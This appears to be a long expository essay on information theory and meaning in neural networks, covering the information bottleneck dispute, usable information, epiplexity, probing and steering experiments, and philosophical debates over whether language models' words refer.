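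Favela and Machery consider reforming the concept of representation, eliminating it, or learning to live with its imprecision, as biologists have done with "gene". Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the last option in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*. They think scientists use the concept to guide research into how nervous systems make perception, memory and decisions possible. Nobody yet knows whether the explanation will involve single neurons, networks or something else, so a strict definition now would rule out possibilities without evidence. A reader replied that scientists who can't specify what they are looking for may not recognize it when they find it, and that no number of correlations will settle what a state is about.

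The reader is right about correlations, but the experiments on place cells went beyond them. Scientists also rely on function, as an example from Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa shows. Pressing on a closed eye makes a person see spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that the cells represent light and not pressure, since only their response to light is related to the function of seeing. If that is right, the cells misrepresent light when a finger presses on the eye. A researcher who measured how much the cells' firing reveals about light and about pressure would find both connections, but would also need to know what eyes are for to call the response to pressure a mistake.

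## Mutual information inside artificial neural networks

Mutual information has been hard to interpret in artificial neural networks, even though researchers can record every unit exactly, repeat any experiment and change any part, which nobody can do with a brain.

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs takes a list of pixel brightnesses as input. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its *weights*, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, the *activation function*, to the sum. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on until the last layer gives a probability for "cat". Training gradually adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the correct labels using the network's predictions.

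Each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality, no layer can carry more information about the label than the previous layer or the original pixels. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how Alain and Bengio trained a simple classifier on each layer of several image networks and found that classifiers trained on deeper layers separated the categories better. An increase in mutual information with the label cannot explain this improvement.

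### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, one of the researchers behind the study of color words, thought that the explanation lay in what the layers discard. In 1999 he and his colleagues had proposed the *information bottleneck*, a rule for choosing a good summary *T* of an input *X* when the goal is to predict a label *Y*. The best summary minimizes

*I*(*X*;*T*) − β *I*(*T*;*Y*),

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with the cost of keeping a bit about the input.

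Take eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs:

| What the summary keeps | Bits about the photograph | Bits about the label | Score if β = 2 | Score if β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph it is | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Cat or dog | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best of these summaries is the one with the lowest score. If β is 2, that summary keeps the species and discards the rest of the photograph. If β is ½, keeping a bit about the label raises the score, so the best summary keeps nothing.

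Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks form such summaries without being specifically trained to do so. They trained a small network on 4,096 input patterns of 12 binary digits, each with a yes-or-no label. During training, they estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and about the label. The information about the label rose during a short fitting phase. The layers then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase.

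Training usually uses small random batches of examples, so each adjustment to the weights is partly random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought that this randomness caused the compression, and that the compression largely explained the networks' success on new examples. The idea was attractive because if a layer's output no longer identifies which photograph the network received, the later layers cannot use an answer memorized for that photograph.

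### Thirty bins

That network's activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. To calculate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019; conference version 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU was already the usual choice in practice. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with other methods of estimating the information.

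They explained the result with a single tanh unit. Its input *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the unit multiplies *x* by a weight before applying tanh. The information that the binned output carries about *x* depends on the weight:

| Weight | Bits, using 30 bins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.15 |

With a weight of 1, the outputs spread over all 30 bins. With a large weight, nearly all of them fall in the two end bins, so one can tell little from the bin beyond the sign of *x*. Weights tend to grow during training, which is enough to produce a compression phase. A ReLU maps half the inputs to zero, but its output has no upper limit, so the outputs for the other half spread out further as the weight grows.

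The tanh unit itself has lost no information. If the weight is 10, an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.99991 and an input of 0.6 gives 0.99999. Both outputs fall into the top bin, but the next layer receives the exact numbers and could respond differently to each.

Without the bins, mutual information cannot usefully measure learning. If the input can take any value in a continuous range, an exact output can identify it to any number of decimal places, so the information is infinite. If the input is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, a tanh layer will almost certainly respond to each pattern differently, so its output identifies the pattern and carries exactly 12 bits before, during and after training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* by shrinking the bins. As they did so, the curves that had risen and fallen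 flattened out at 12 bits.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew that mutual information has this weakness in deterministic networks. In a section on "the crucial role of noise", they recommended treating outputs as probabilities. But Saxe and colleagues pointed out that the networks ran without noise or binning, so it was unclear why robustness to either should matter for performance.

### What the bins were measuring

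Goldfeld and colleagues built noise into their networks by adding a small random number to the output of each hidden unit. This makes the mutual information finite and lets it change. A network for recognizing handwritten digits made about 50 errors on its test images with or without this noise.

In one of their examples, a single noisy tanh unit has to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. Its weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output, and the output carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart. If they move far enough apart that the noise no longer confuses any of them, they carry 2 bits. Later, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 all approach the lower end of the tanh curve, where the noise blurs them together. Once those three are indistinguishable, the output carries 0.81 bits about the input, which equals the entropy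 of the label.

This kind of compression is real and is caused by *clustering*, in which the network's responses to members of the same class move closer together. Networks without noise also form clusters, which reduces the number of occupied bins. The 2017 experiment had therefore detected a real change in the geometry of the network's internal states, but the amount of information stayed the same.

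The proposed link between compression and performance had less support. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one noisy network in the ordinary way and another with a constraint that kept its units away from the flat ends of the activation curve. The ordinary network compressed and classified 97% of test cases correctly, while the constrained one hardly compressed and classified 98% correctly. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that did well without compressing, and others that compressed and did badly. When they trained networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness of small batches, the tanh networks compressed just as before.

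Saxe and colleagues found support for one part of Tishby's intuition. When they added inputs that were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about those inputs. But this happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a separate phase, and the layers' total information about the input could still increase.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether compression is a general feature of training, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to the difficulty of estimating mutual information. Some researchers have measured a different quantity instead. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested five activation functions and found that the standard measure showed compression only for tanh. Their alternative measure showed a compression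 phase for all five. It is based on *synergy*, the information that several inputs provide together but not separately, as when two coins jointly determine whether they match. They still used binning because better estimators were too slow to run throughout training, so their curves show trends in a binned quantity.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. They used OLMo2, a family of models whose developers release copies saved at intervals during training. In the 7-billion-weight model, the estimated information about the coming text first rose, and then the estimated information about the input fell. The 1-billion-weight model completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the theoretical optimum. Across 47 models from several developers,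 the ratio of output information to input information correlated at 0.52 with scores on six standard tests.

Their estimator treats each internal state as a direction, compares it with a set of randomly chosen reference directions, and calculates the entropy of the matches. Conklin and colleagues say they do not claim to measure a model's true entropy, only a quantity comparable between models given the same text. This is reasonable, and a correlation of 0.52 suggests the quantity tracks something important. But the quantity depends on how widely the states spread out at a chosen resolution, as the 30-bin estimate did. If a layer's exact numbers still identify the current word, the exact mutual information with that word hasn't fallen.

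The bottleneck also has a use that doesn't depend on the dispute. Engineers can make a network discard information by adding noise to it and including an estimate of the bottleneck objective in its training, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) does.

### Information for a reader with limited computing power

Shannon's measure gives the same value to a clear message and a scrambled one if somebody could, in principle, unscramble it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed this by specifying the reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any method in V can achieve in predicting *Y* without seeing *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing *X*. The usable information is the difference:

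*I*ᵥ(*X*→*Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*).

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose a headquarters sends its garrison a long letter, worded differently every day, that orders either an attack or a retreat with equal probability. It encrypts the letter with RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key, held only by the garrison, to decrypt. Only one letter could have produced the encrypted text, so an enemy who intercepted it and had unlimited computing power could find the letter by trying every possibility. The mutual information between the encrypted text and the order is therefore 1 bit.

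A real enemy, with ordinary computers and no key, can do no better than give each order a probability of 50%. The cross-entropy is 1 bit with the intercepted text and 1 bit without it, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. The garrison decrypts the letter and reads the order. For a reader of the decrypted letter, the cross-entropy is zero and the usable information is 1 bit. (The letter has to be long and unpredictable. If there were only two possible letters, the enemy could encrypt both with the public key and see which one matched.)

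Decryption has raised the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) denies that it is one, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. They agree on the facts. The inequality applies to Shannon's mutual information, which stayed at 1 bit throughout, and not to usable information.

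A similar calculation solves the puzzle about layers. As in the color-blind cone example, suppose we toss two fair coins, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if they differ. Together the coins carry 1 bit about the label. Suppose also that a reader can only multiply each coin's value by a weight, add the results and turn the sum into a probability. Any weights that improve the prediction for some of the four combinations make it worse for others. The reader can do no better than answer 50% every time, so the usable information is zero.

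Suppose a new layer passes *a* and *b* along unchanged and adds one unit, *c*, which is 1 only when both coins are 1. The sum *a* + *b* − 2*c* is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match, so the same simple reader can now predict the label perfectly. The new layer leaves the Shannon information at 1 bit but raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. The last layer of an image network is a similarly simple reader, and training the earlier layers makes information about the label usable to it.

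Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information, since a researcher can train a predictor from V and test how well it performs. It depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a reader with limited computing power gets more usable information about the product from the primes than about the primes from the product.

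The drawback is that someone has to choose V. Spiridonov and colleagues chose a reader that estimates a layer's input from its output using only weighted sums, and applied it to nine image networks. In seven of them, among the layers that take in more than one point at a time, the share of the input's variation that the reader could recover fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. More powerful readers recovered more wherever a layer reduced its input to fewer numbers. This reduction predicted the losses more consistently than depth did. Compared with random weights, training raised the recoverable share in some cases and lowered it in others, which doesn't fit the simple account that learning consists of forgetting the input.

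### Epiplexity

Measuring usable information requires a label to predict. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked how much a learner with limited computing power could learn from data before anyone has chosen a task.

Data can be described in two parts: a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data using those probabilities. Consider the program that makes the total shortest while running within a time limit *T*. Its length in bits is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the regularities worth writing down. The average number of extra bits is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random.

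A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can specify that every sequence is equally likely. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, since the seed determines all of it. But if the generator is secure, nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can distinguish the output from coin tosses, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero, since it has no structure that anyone could learn with that much computing power.

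Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under every rule, the first row determines the last, so the last row has zero Shannon entropy given the first row and the rule. But the models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide in partly predictable ways and was the only one of the three rules with high epiplexity.

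The measure bears on an old objection to information theory. Carnap and Bar-Hillel held that a theorem adds no information to the axioms it follows from. AlphaZero, a 2018 program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, raises the same problem, because its short rules and training procedure already determined everything it would learn. However, someone who lacks the computing power to run the training gains much more from the finished program than from the rules.

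The order of the data also affects epiplexity, although the total Shannon information is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games recorded as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games recorded with the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is routine, but working back to the moves takes more understanding of the board. The second format had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were much better at a new task, judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

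In practice, researchers estimate epiplexity from a model's learning curve. If the model needs 6 bits to encode a word early in training and would need only 4 by the end, that word adds 2 bits to the estimate. This shortcut usually gives a figure several times higher than a slower, more rigorous method does, though the two tend to rank data sets similarly. Text had more epiplexity than chess games or small photographs when measured by the rigorous method. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random, mostly the unpredictable details of individual pixels.

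These comparisons may help developers choose training data, but epiplexity is an amount, like entropy. Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether the structure a model has learned is relevant to a given task. Epiplexity can also fall when computing power rises. With enough computing power, a model predicting rule 54 can apply the rule 48 times instead of using a longer program containing facts about colliding patterns.

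### Probes

To find out what information a network's internal states carry, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some feature of the input from one layer's activity. For example, a probe might use a language model's activity to predict whether a word is a noun. The experimenter does the decoding, as in studies that decode brain scans, and supplies the right answers during training.

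A probe's success can mislead if the probe, rather than the network, computes the label. By the data processing inequality, a perfect probe with unlimited power would do at least as well on the raw text as on any layer, so its success on a layer would show nothing about what the network had computed. Many researchers therefore prefer probes that can only form weighted sums. Others want the most powerful probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information in a layer. In the two-coin example, a weak probe would miss the label even if later layers could easily compute it.

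*Control tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test how well a probe can succeed by memorizing. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can learn them only by memorizing which label goes with each word. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech 95% of the time and random labels 92%, while another scores 93% and 60%. The second probe is better evidence that the layer makes parts of speech easy to read. Researchers also run probes on networks with random weights to see how much of the probes' success depends on the network's training.

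A probe may also pick up the wrong feature. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a language model's activity whether a statement was true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes fail when statements are changed in simple ways, such as by adding "not". The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in their training examples. As with the red apples, the remedy is to test on cases where one feature is present without the other.

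Even a probe that passes these checks doesn't show that the network uses the feature. A unit in the cat-and-dog network might register whether a photograph was taken indoors, even though every weight leading out of the unit is zero. A probe could then read the feature perfectly, but deleting the unit would not change any of the network's answers.

### Changing the internal states

Interventions directly test whether a network uses the information it carries. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and observes whether the output changes. The conclusion depends on which output is measured. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured the effect of patching on a probe's decisions, so it makes no claim about how the model predicts words.

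*It's How You Ask* (2026) combined probes with patching to study gender-associated wording in a language model with 28 layers. The probes could detect the wording from layer 1 onward and did best at layer 5. The study then patched each layer in turn for 1,034 pairs of prompts and measured the shift in the model's output probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average extra length of messages when their code is designed for the wrong probabilities, and it is zero if the probabilities don't change. The largest average shifts, between 6.4 and 6.6, came from patching layers 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7.

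The study concludes from this agreement that the states its probes identified are "functionally meaningful". The shifts do show that activity in the early layers affects the output. But almost everything the model receives from a prompt passes through those layers, so replacing a whole layer's activity there is much like replacing the prompt, and brings in every other difference between the two prompts. Layer 0 was among the most influential layers, although the probes did best five layers later. To show that the model uses the pattern a probe found, a researcher has to change that pattern while keeping the rest of the layer's activity the same.

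*Steering* comes closer to this. The researcher shifts the internal state slightly along the direction the probe uses to tell two classes apart. Any shift might disturb the model, so the experiment needs control shifts of the same size. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction for "correct answer" on 200 questions and tested steering on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, an open language model, a random shift lowered the share of correct answers by 0.8 percentage points, and a shift at right angles to the fitted direction lowered it by 0.3. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain any clear effect of shifting that model along the fitted direction.

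Such an effect would still not show what the direction represents. The study counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with a list of right answers than with a list of wrong ones. A push that changed the model's wording could therefore raise the score without making the answers more accurate.

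## Predicting text and knowing what it means

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text. Shannon did the same task by hand in 1948, when he wanted to show how closely a source defined only by statistics could resemble English. Using 26 letters and a space, he produced samples that imitated more and more of the language's patterns:

| What the sample imitates | How it begins |
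|---|---|
| Nothing (all 27 symbols equally likely) | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| Frequencies of letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| Frequencies of letter pairs | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| Frequencies of letter triples | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| Frequencies of words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| Frequencies of word pairs | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

For the letter pairs, Shannon opened a book at random and copied a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he found that letter again, and copied the letter that followed it. He used the same procedure with words to produce the last sample. He stopped there because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

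Shannon noticed that the samples read reasonably well over about twice the range he had used to make them. The last sample takes account only of neighboring words, but it contains a run of ten, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", that could occur in a real sentence. These words don't report an attack on anyone, because they were selected from a book by chance.

Shannon put the redundancy of English at roughly 50%. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If a reader can restore a text with half its letters missing, the redundancy must be more than 50%. Completely random typing has 4.75 bits per character, and a redundancy of 50% reduces that to about 2.4. But Shannon counted only patterns extending over about eight letters, and longer patterns make text easier to predict. Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character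 for their typist implies a redundancy of about 79%.

A table of frequencies can't capture such long patterns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten words, and almost none have ever occurred. A language model therefore has to estimate probabilities for sequences that weren't in its training text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how. The model divides text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a *vector*, a list of numbers, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. As a result, tokens that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

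### Three ways to finish a sentence

Suppose that in some collection of text, "The soup is" continues with one of three words, and that two models predict which:

| Next word | Share in the text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| cold | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| salty | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If a model gave the actual next word a probability of *q*, encoding that word with the model's predictions takes log₂(1/*q*) bits. The cross-entropy is the average,

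−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is a word's share in the text and *qᵢ* is the model's probability for it. Model A scores ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the three shares and so the lowest score possible. Model B scores ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.75. During training nobody needs to know the shares, because averaging log₂(1/*q*) over the words that actually occur gives the same result in the long run.

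The cross-entropy formula doesn't include what a word like "soup" refers to. Renaming the words throughout the text and in the models' vocabularies would leave both scores the same, just as renaming the armies' orders left their entropy the same. The formula also doesn't include whether the text is true. If the text often repeats the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains, a model lowers its cross-entropy by predicting that claim wherever it comes up.

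### Tokens instead of bits

In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) hopes to bring meaning into information theory by replacing the bit with the token as its basic unit. Bai considers the bit devoid of semantic content and the token "the atomic carrier of meaning and reasoning". The change is meant to extend the theory from Weaver's technical level to his levels of meaning and effectiveness.

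The central quantity in Bai's theory is *directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced for channels with feedback. It measures how much the history of one series helps to predict the next item of another, for someone who already knows the second series' own past:

*I*(*X* → *Y*) = Σ *I*(*X*₁…*Xᵢ*; *Yᵢ* | *Y*₁…*Yᵢ*₋₁).

Suppose someone in Chicago tosses a coin every morning, and someone in Boston posts the result a day later. The directed information from Chicago to Boston is one bit a day, and from Boston to Chicago it is zero. Mutual information is the same in both directions. Directed information suits language models because they produce each token from the ones before it. Bai uses it to define a function relating information to distortion for training on text, and another function for later training with rewards.

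Directed information doesn't measure meaning, because renaming the tokens one-to-one leaves it unchanged. Bai measures semantic distortion by comparing the distances among vectors, which don't depend on the tokens' names either. The function for rewards more plausibly involves meaning, but only because people or tests supply the rewards.

Like mutual information, directed information can't show whether changing one series would change the other. Bai argues that next-token prediction in language models likewise rests on statistics over time and not on genuine logical reasoning.

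A language model's training objective ignores meaning, but it doesn't follow, as people often assume, that the trained model lacks it. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring, and a formula for reproductive success has no term for leopards. Yet selection produced monkeys with an alarm call that, on functional theories of content, means "leopard". *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that nobody can determine what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Concluding that the trained model lacks meaning therefore requires a further premise about what a system can learn by predicting text.

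### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, supply such a premise. By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. By "meaning" they mean the relation between a form and the *communicative intent* that someone can use it to convey, and such intents concern something outside language. "Open the window!" concerns a window. Their argument runs:

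1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data consists of form alone.
3. Form alone does not fix that relation.
4. Therefore, the model does not learn meaning.

They illustrate it with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

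The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only need to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to. A may be satisfied, but only because A gives the reply its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real things.

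They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its answers advised A to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that arithmetic problems like this were beyond "any pure LM". They also expected that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs and outputs, could not work out what a program would do when run.

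### More than text

Bender and Koller's second premise no longer describes the leading models. Developers now train models on images as well as text, let them run programs and read the results, and reward answers that another program has checked. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and say their argument doesn't cover a system that learns from other evidence. They accept that photographs paired with text could help a model learn meaning. They also grant that tests in the Java code, which state what a program should return for a given input, could provide partial grounding to a learner equipped to recognize them.

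A false premise doesn't make the conclusion false, though. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people call grounding and consider the relevant one to be *referential* grounding, the connection between an internal state and what it stands for. They argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A model trained on captioned photographs learns a new correlation between vectors for pictures and vectors for words, but like any correlation, it can't be false.

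They have more hope for training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers like the better-rated ones. They think this can give the model the kind of causal history with the world that meaning needs. Training on answers that can be checked, such as programs, may do so too. When a program fails its tests, training makes the model less likely to write programs like it, however common they are in the training text. The standard of success then comes from outside the text, and on functional theories a state can get its content from having been selected for meeting such a standard. Human ratings are a weaker standard than tests because people may reward an answer that merely sounds true.

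### What text gives away

The third premise conflates two claims. Even if form doesn't determine what words refer to, it may still carry a great deal of information about those things. People write "storm" more often when there are storms, so a collection of dated weather diaries has mutual information with the weather. A network trained only on the diaries can retain some of that information. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Those measurements are useful because gravity produced the movement, just as human thought produced the text.

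Bender and Koller concede part of this. They write that whatever the octopus has learned is a reflection of what A and B intended, but they deny that the reflection is enough. They are right that relations among words don't fully determine what the words refer to. Someone who knew only that north is opposite south, that east is opposite west, and that each is a quarter turn from the next could not point north. Once told which way north and east are, that person could point in any direction. Piantadosi and Hill cite similar results for models. Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text had recovered much of the geometry of color, and Patel and Pavlick found that a few examples linking words to actual colors or directions let models place other colors or directions correctly.

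*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites a related finding against the octopus test. Researchers can map the vectors that language models assign to words onto the vectors that vision models assign to images, which lets them retrieve the right visual concept from a word. This would be impossible if text contained nothing about how things look. The mapping doesn't enable the language model to see, since someone still has to provide the vision model and the map.

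### Postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill also reject the first premise, because they think meaning depends mainly on how concepts relate to each other. "Justice" has meaning although nobody can point to it, and an "aphid-sized accordion" is easy to understand even if none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, exist only online, or be larger than a house, and people would recognize it as a stamp because somebody pays for it so that a letter will be delivered. On this view, called *conceptual role* theory, the meaning of "postage stamp" consists largely of its connections with concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. A model that has those connections has part of the meaning. The octopus also has part of the meaning of "coconut", but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a word's role, important only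 for some words.

This is a good account of stamps, but a pattern of relations can fit more than one subject. The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give the example of "and" in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. A sentence joined by "and" is true only if both of its parts are true. An electronic AND-gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, but its output isn't about truth. They conclude that a model's "and" means *and* only if the strings on either side already express something true or false. The same worry applies to a large vocabulary, though less strongly than to one word, because very few other subjects share all the relations among payments, letters, stamps and the rest of the language.

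### Robins, penguins and compression

If meaning depends partly on relations between concepts, researchers can compare a model's relations with people's. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, did so using psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people judged how well items fit a category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The experiments together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took the vectors for the same words from more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion weights, and used a standard program to sort them into clusters.

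The clusters matched the human categories far better than chance. On a scale based on mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Because the clusters have no names, a match shows that a model groups robins with sparrows, but not that it connects the group with actual birds.

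Within categories, the models' agreement with people was weak. If a model represents typicality as people do, its vector for "bird" should be closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin." For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories by adding two quantities:

*L* = *I*(*X*;*C*) + β × distortion.

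*I*(*X*;*C*) is the information that an item's category provides about which item it is, like the bits about the photograph in the information bottleneck. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its category. Broad categories reduce *I*(*X*;*C*) but usually raise distortion, so a low score means a good compromise between compressing items and keeping similar ones together. With β = 1, the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because they preserve nuances needed for flexible reasoning.

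The scores are poor evidence for that contrast. The distances come from the models' vectors, and the clustering program works by making the squares of those distances small. People formed their categories without access to the vectors, so their categories were almost bound to score worse. A fair comparison would need a measure of distance taken from people, such as the color map that Zaslavsky and colleagues used. The models' compression scores also did not correlate with their results on a broad test of knowledge. The finding about typicality doesn't depend on the clustering, so it is better evidence that people and models organize categories differently. However, it concerns vectors for words in isolation or in short, neutral sentences, so it doesn't show how a model would answer a question about which birds are typical.

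### Borrowing a reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but doubt that a speaker has to learn the connection between a word and what it refers to. In their example, Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which he repeats to a friend. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that result, but it is still about Peano. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so his beliefs can't make the name refer to Peano. Under *externalism*, the theory Mandelkern and Linzen defend, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

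Language models also get their words from people who used them to refer to things. On this view, text is more than form because it has a history. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone, because it would lack that history. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants do not. If it does, its word "coconut" would refer to coconuts even if Bender and Koller are right that a model doesn't learn the relation between the word and coconuts.

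Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the most developed reply. They argue that to borrow a word's reference, one must intend to use the word as others do. The philosopher Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, made the same point with the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. That person got the name from the community but isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

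Intentions also settle what ambiguous words mean. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so "bat" must mean what Sita intended, even though the other meaning would make the sentence true. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has no intentions of this kind, so when it writes "bat" there is no fact about which meaning the word has. Readers supply a meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and they can learn a good deal that way.

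Part of their case is that the token for "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning is relevant. That is true at a model's input, but later layers combine each vector with information from the surrounding words, so "bat" produces different internal states in a sentence about caves and a sentence about baseball. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that an intention need not be a conscious thought and can be an internal representation that leads to the words. Researchers can test whether an internal state has that effect by changing it, but they would still have to show that the state represents flying mammals, which is again a question about grounding.

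The argument of the two codebooks also applies to a whole language, and it doesn't depend on these details. A community might speak English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had exactly the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. The model is therefore sensitive to the statistics and not to the meanings.

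The assumption that the statistics stay the same is hard to satisfy. If just "hot" and "cold" swapped meanings, people would write that ice is hot, and the model would learn something different. For every sentence to stay the same, the meanings of "ice", "fire", "melt" and many other words would have to change too, and speakers would still need a reason to write all the same things. Still, the example shows that text alone can't determine a single interpretation.

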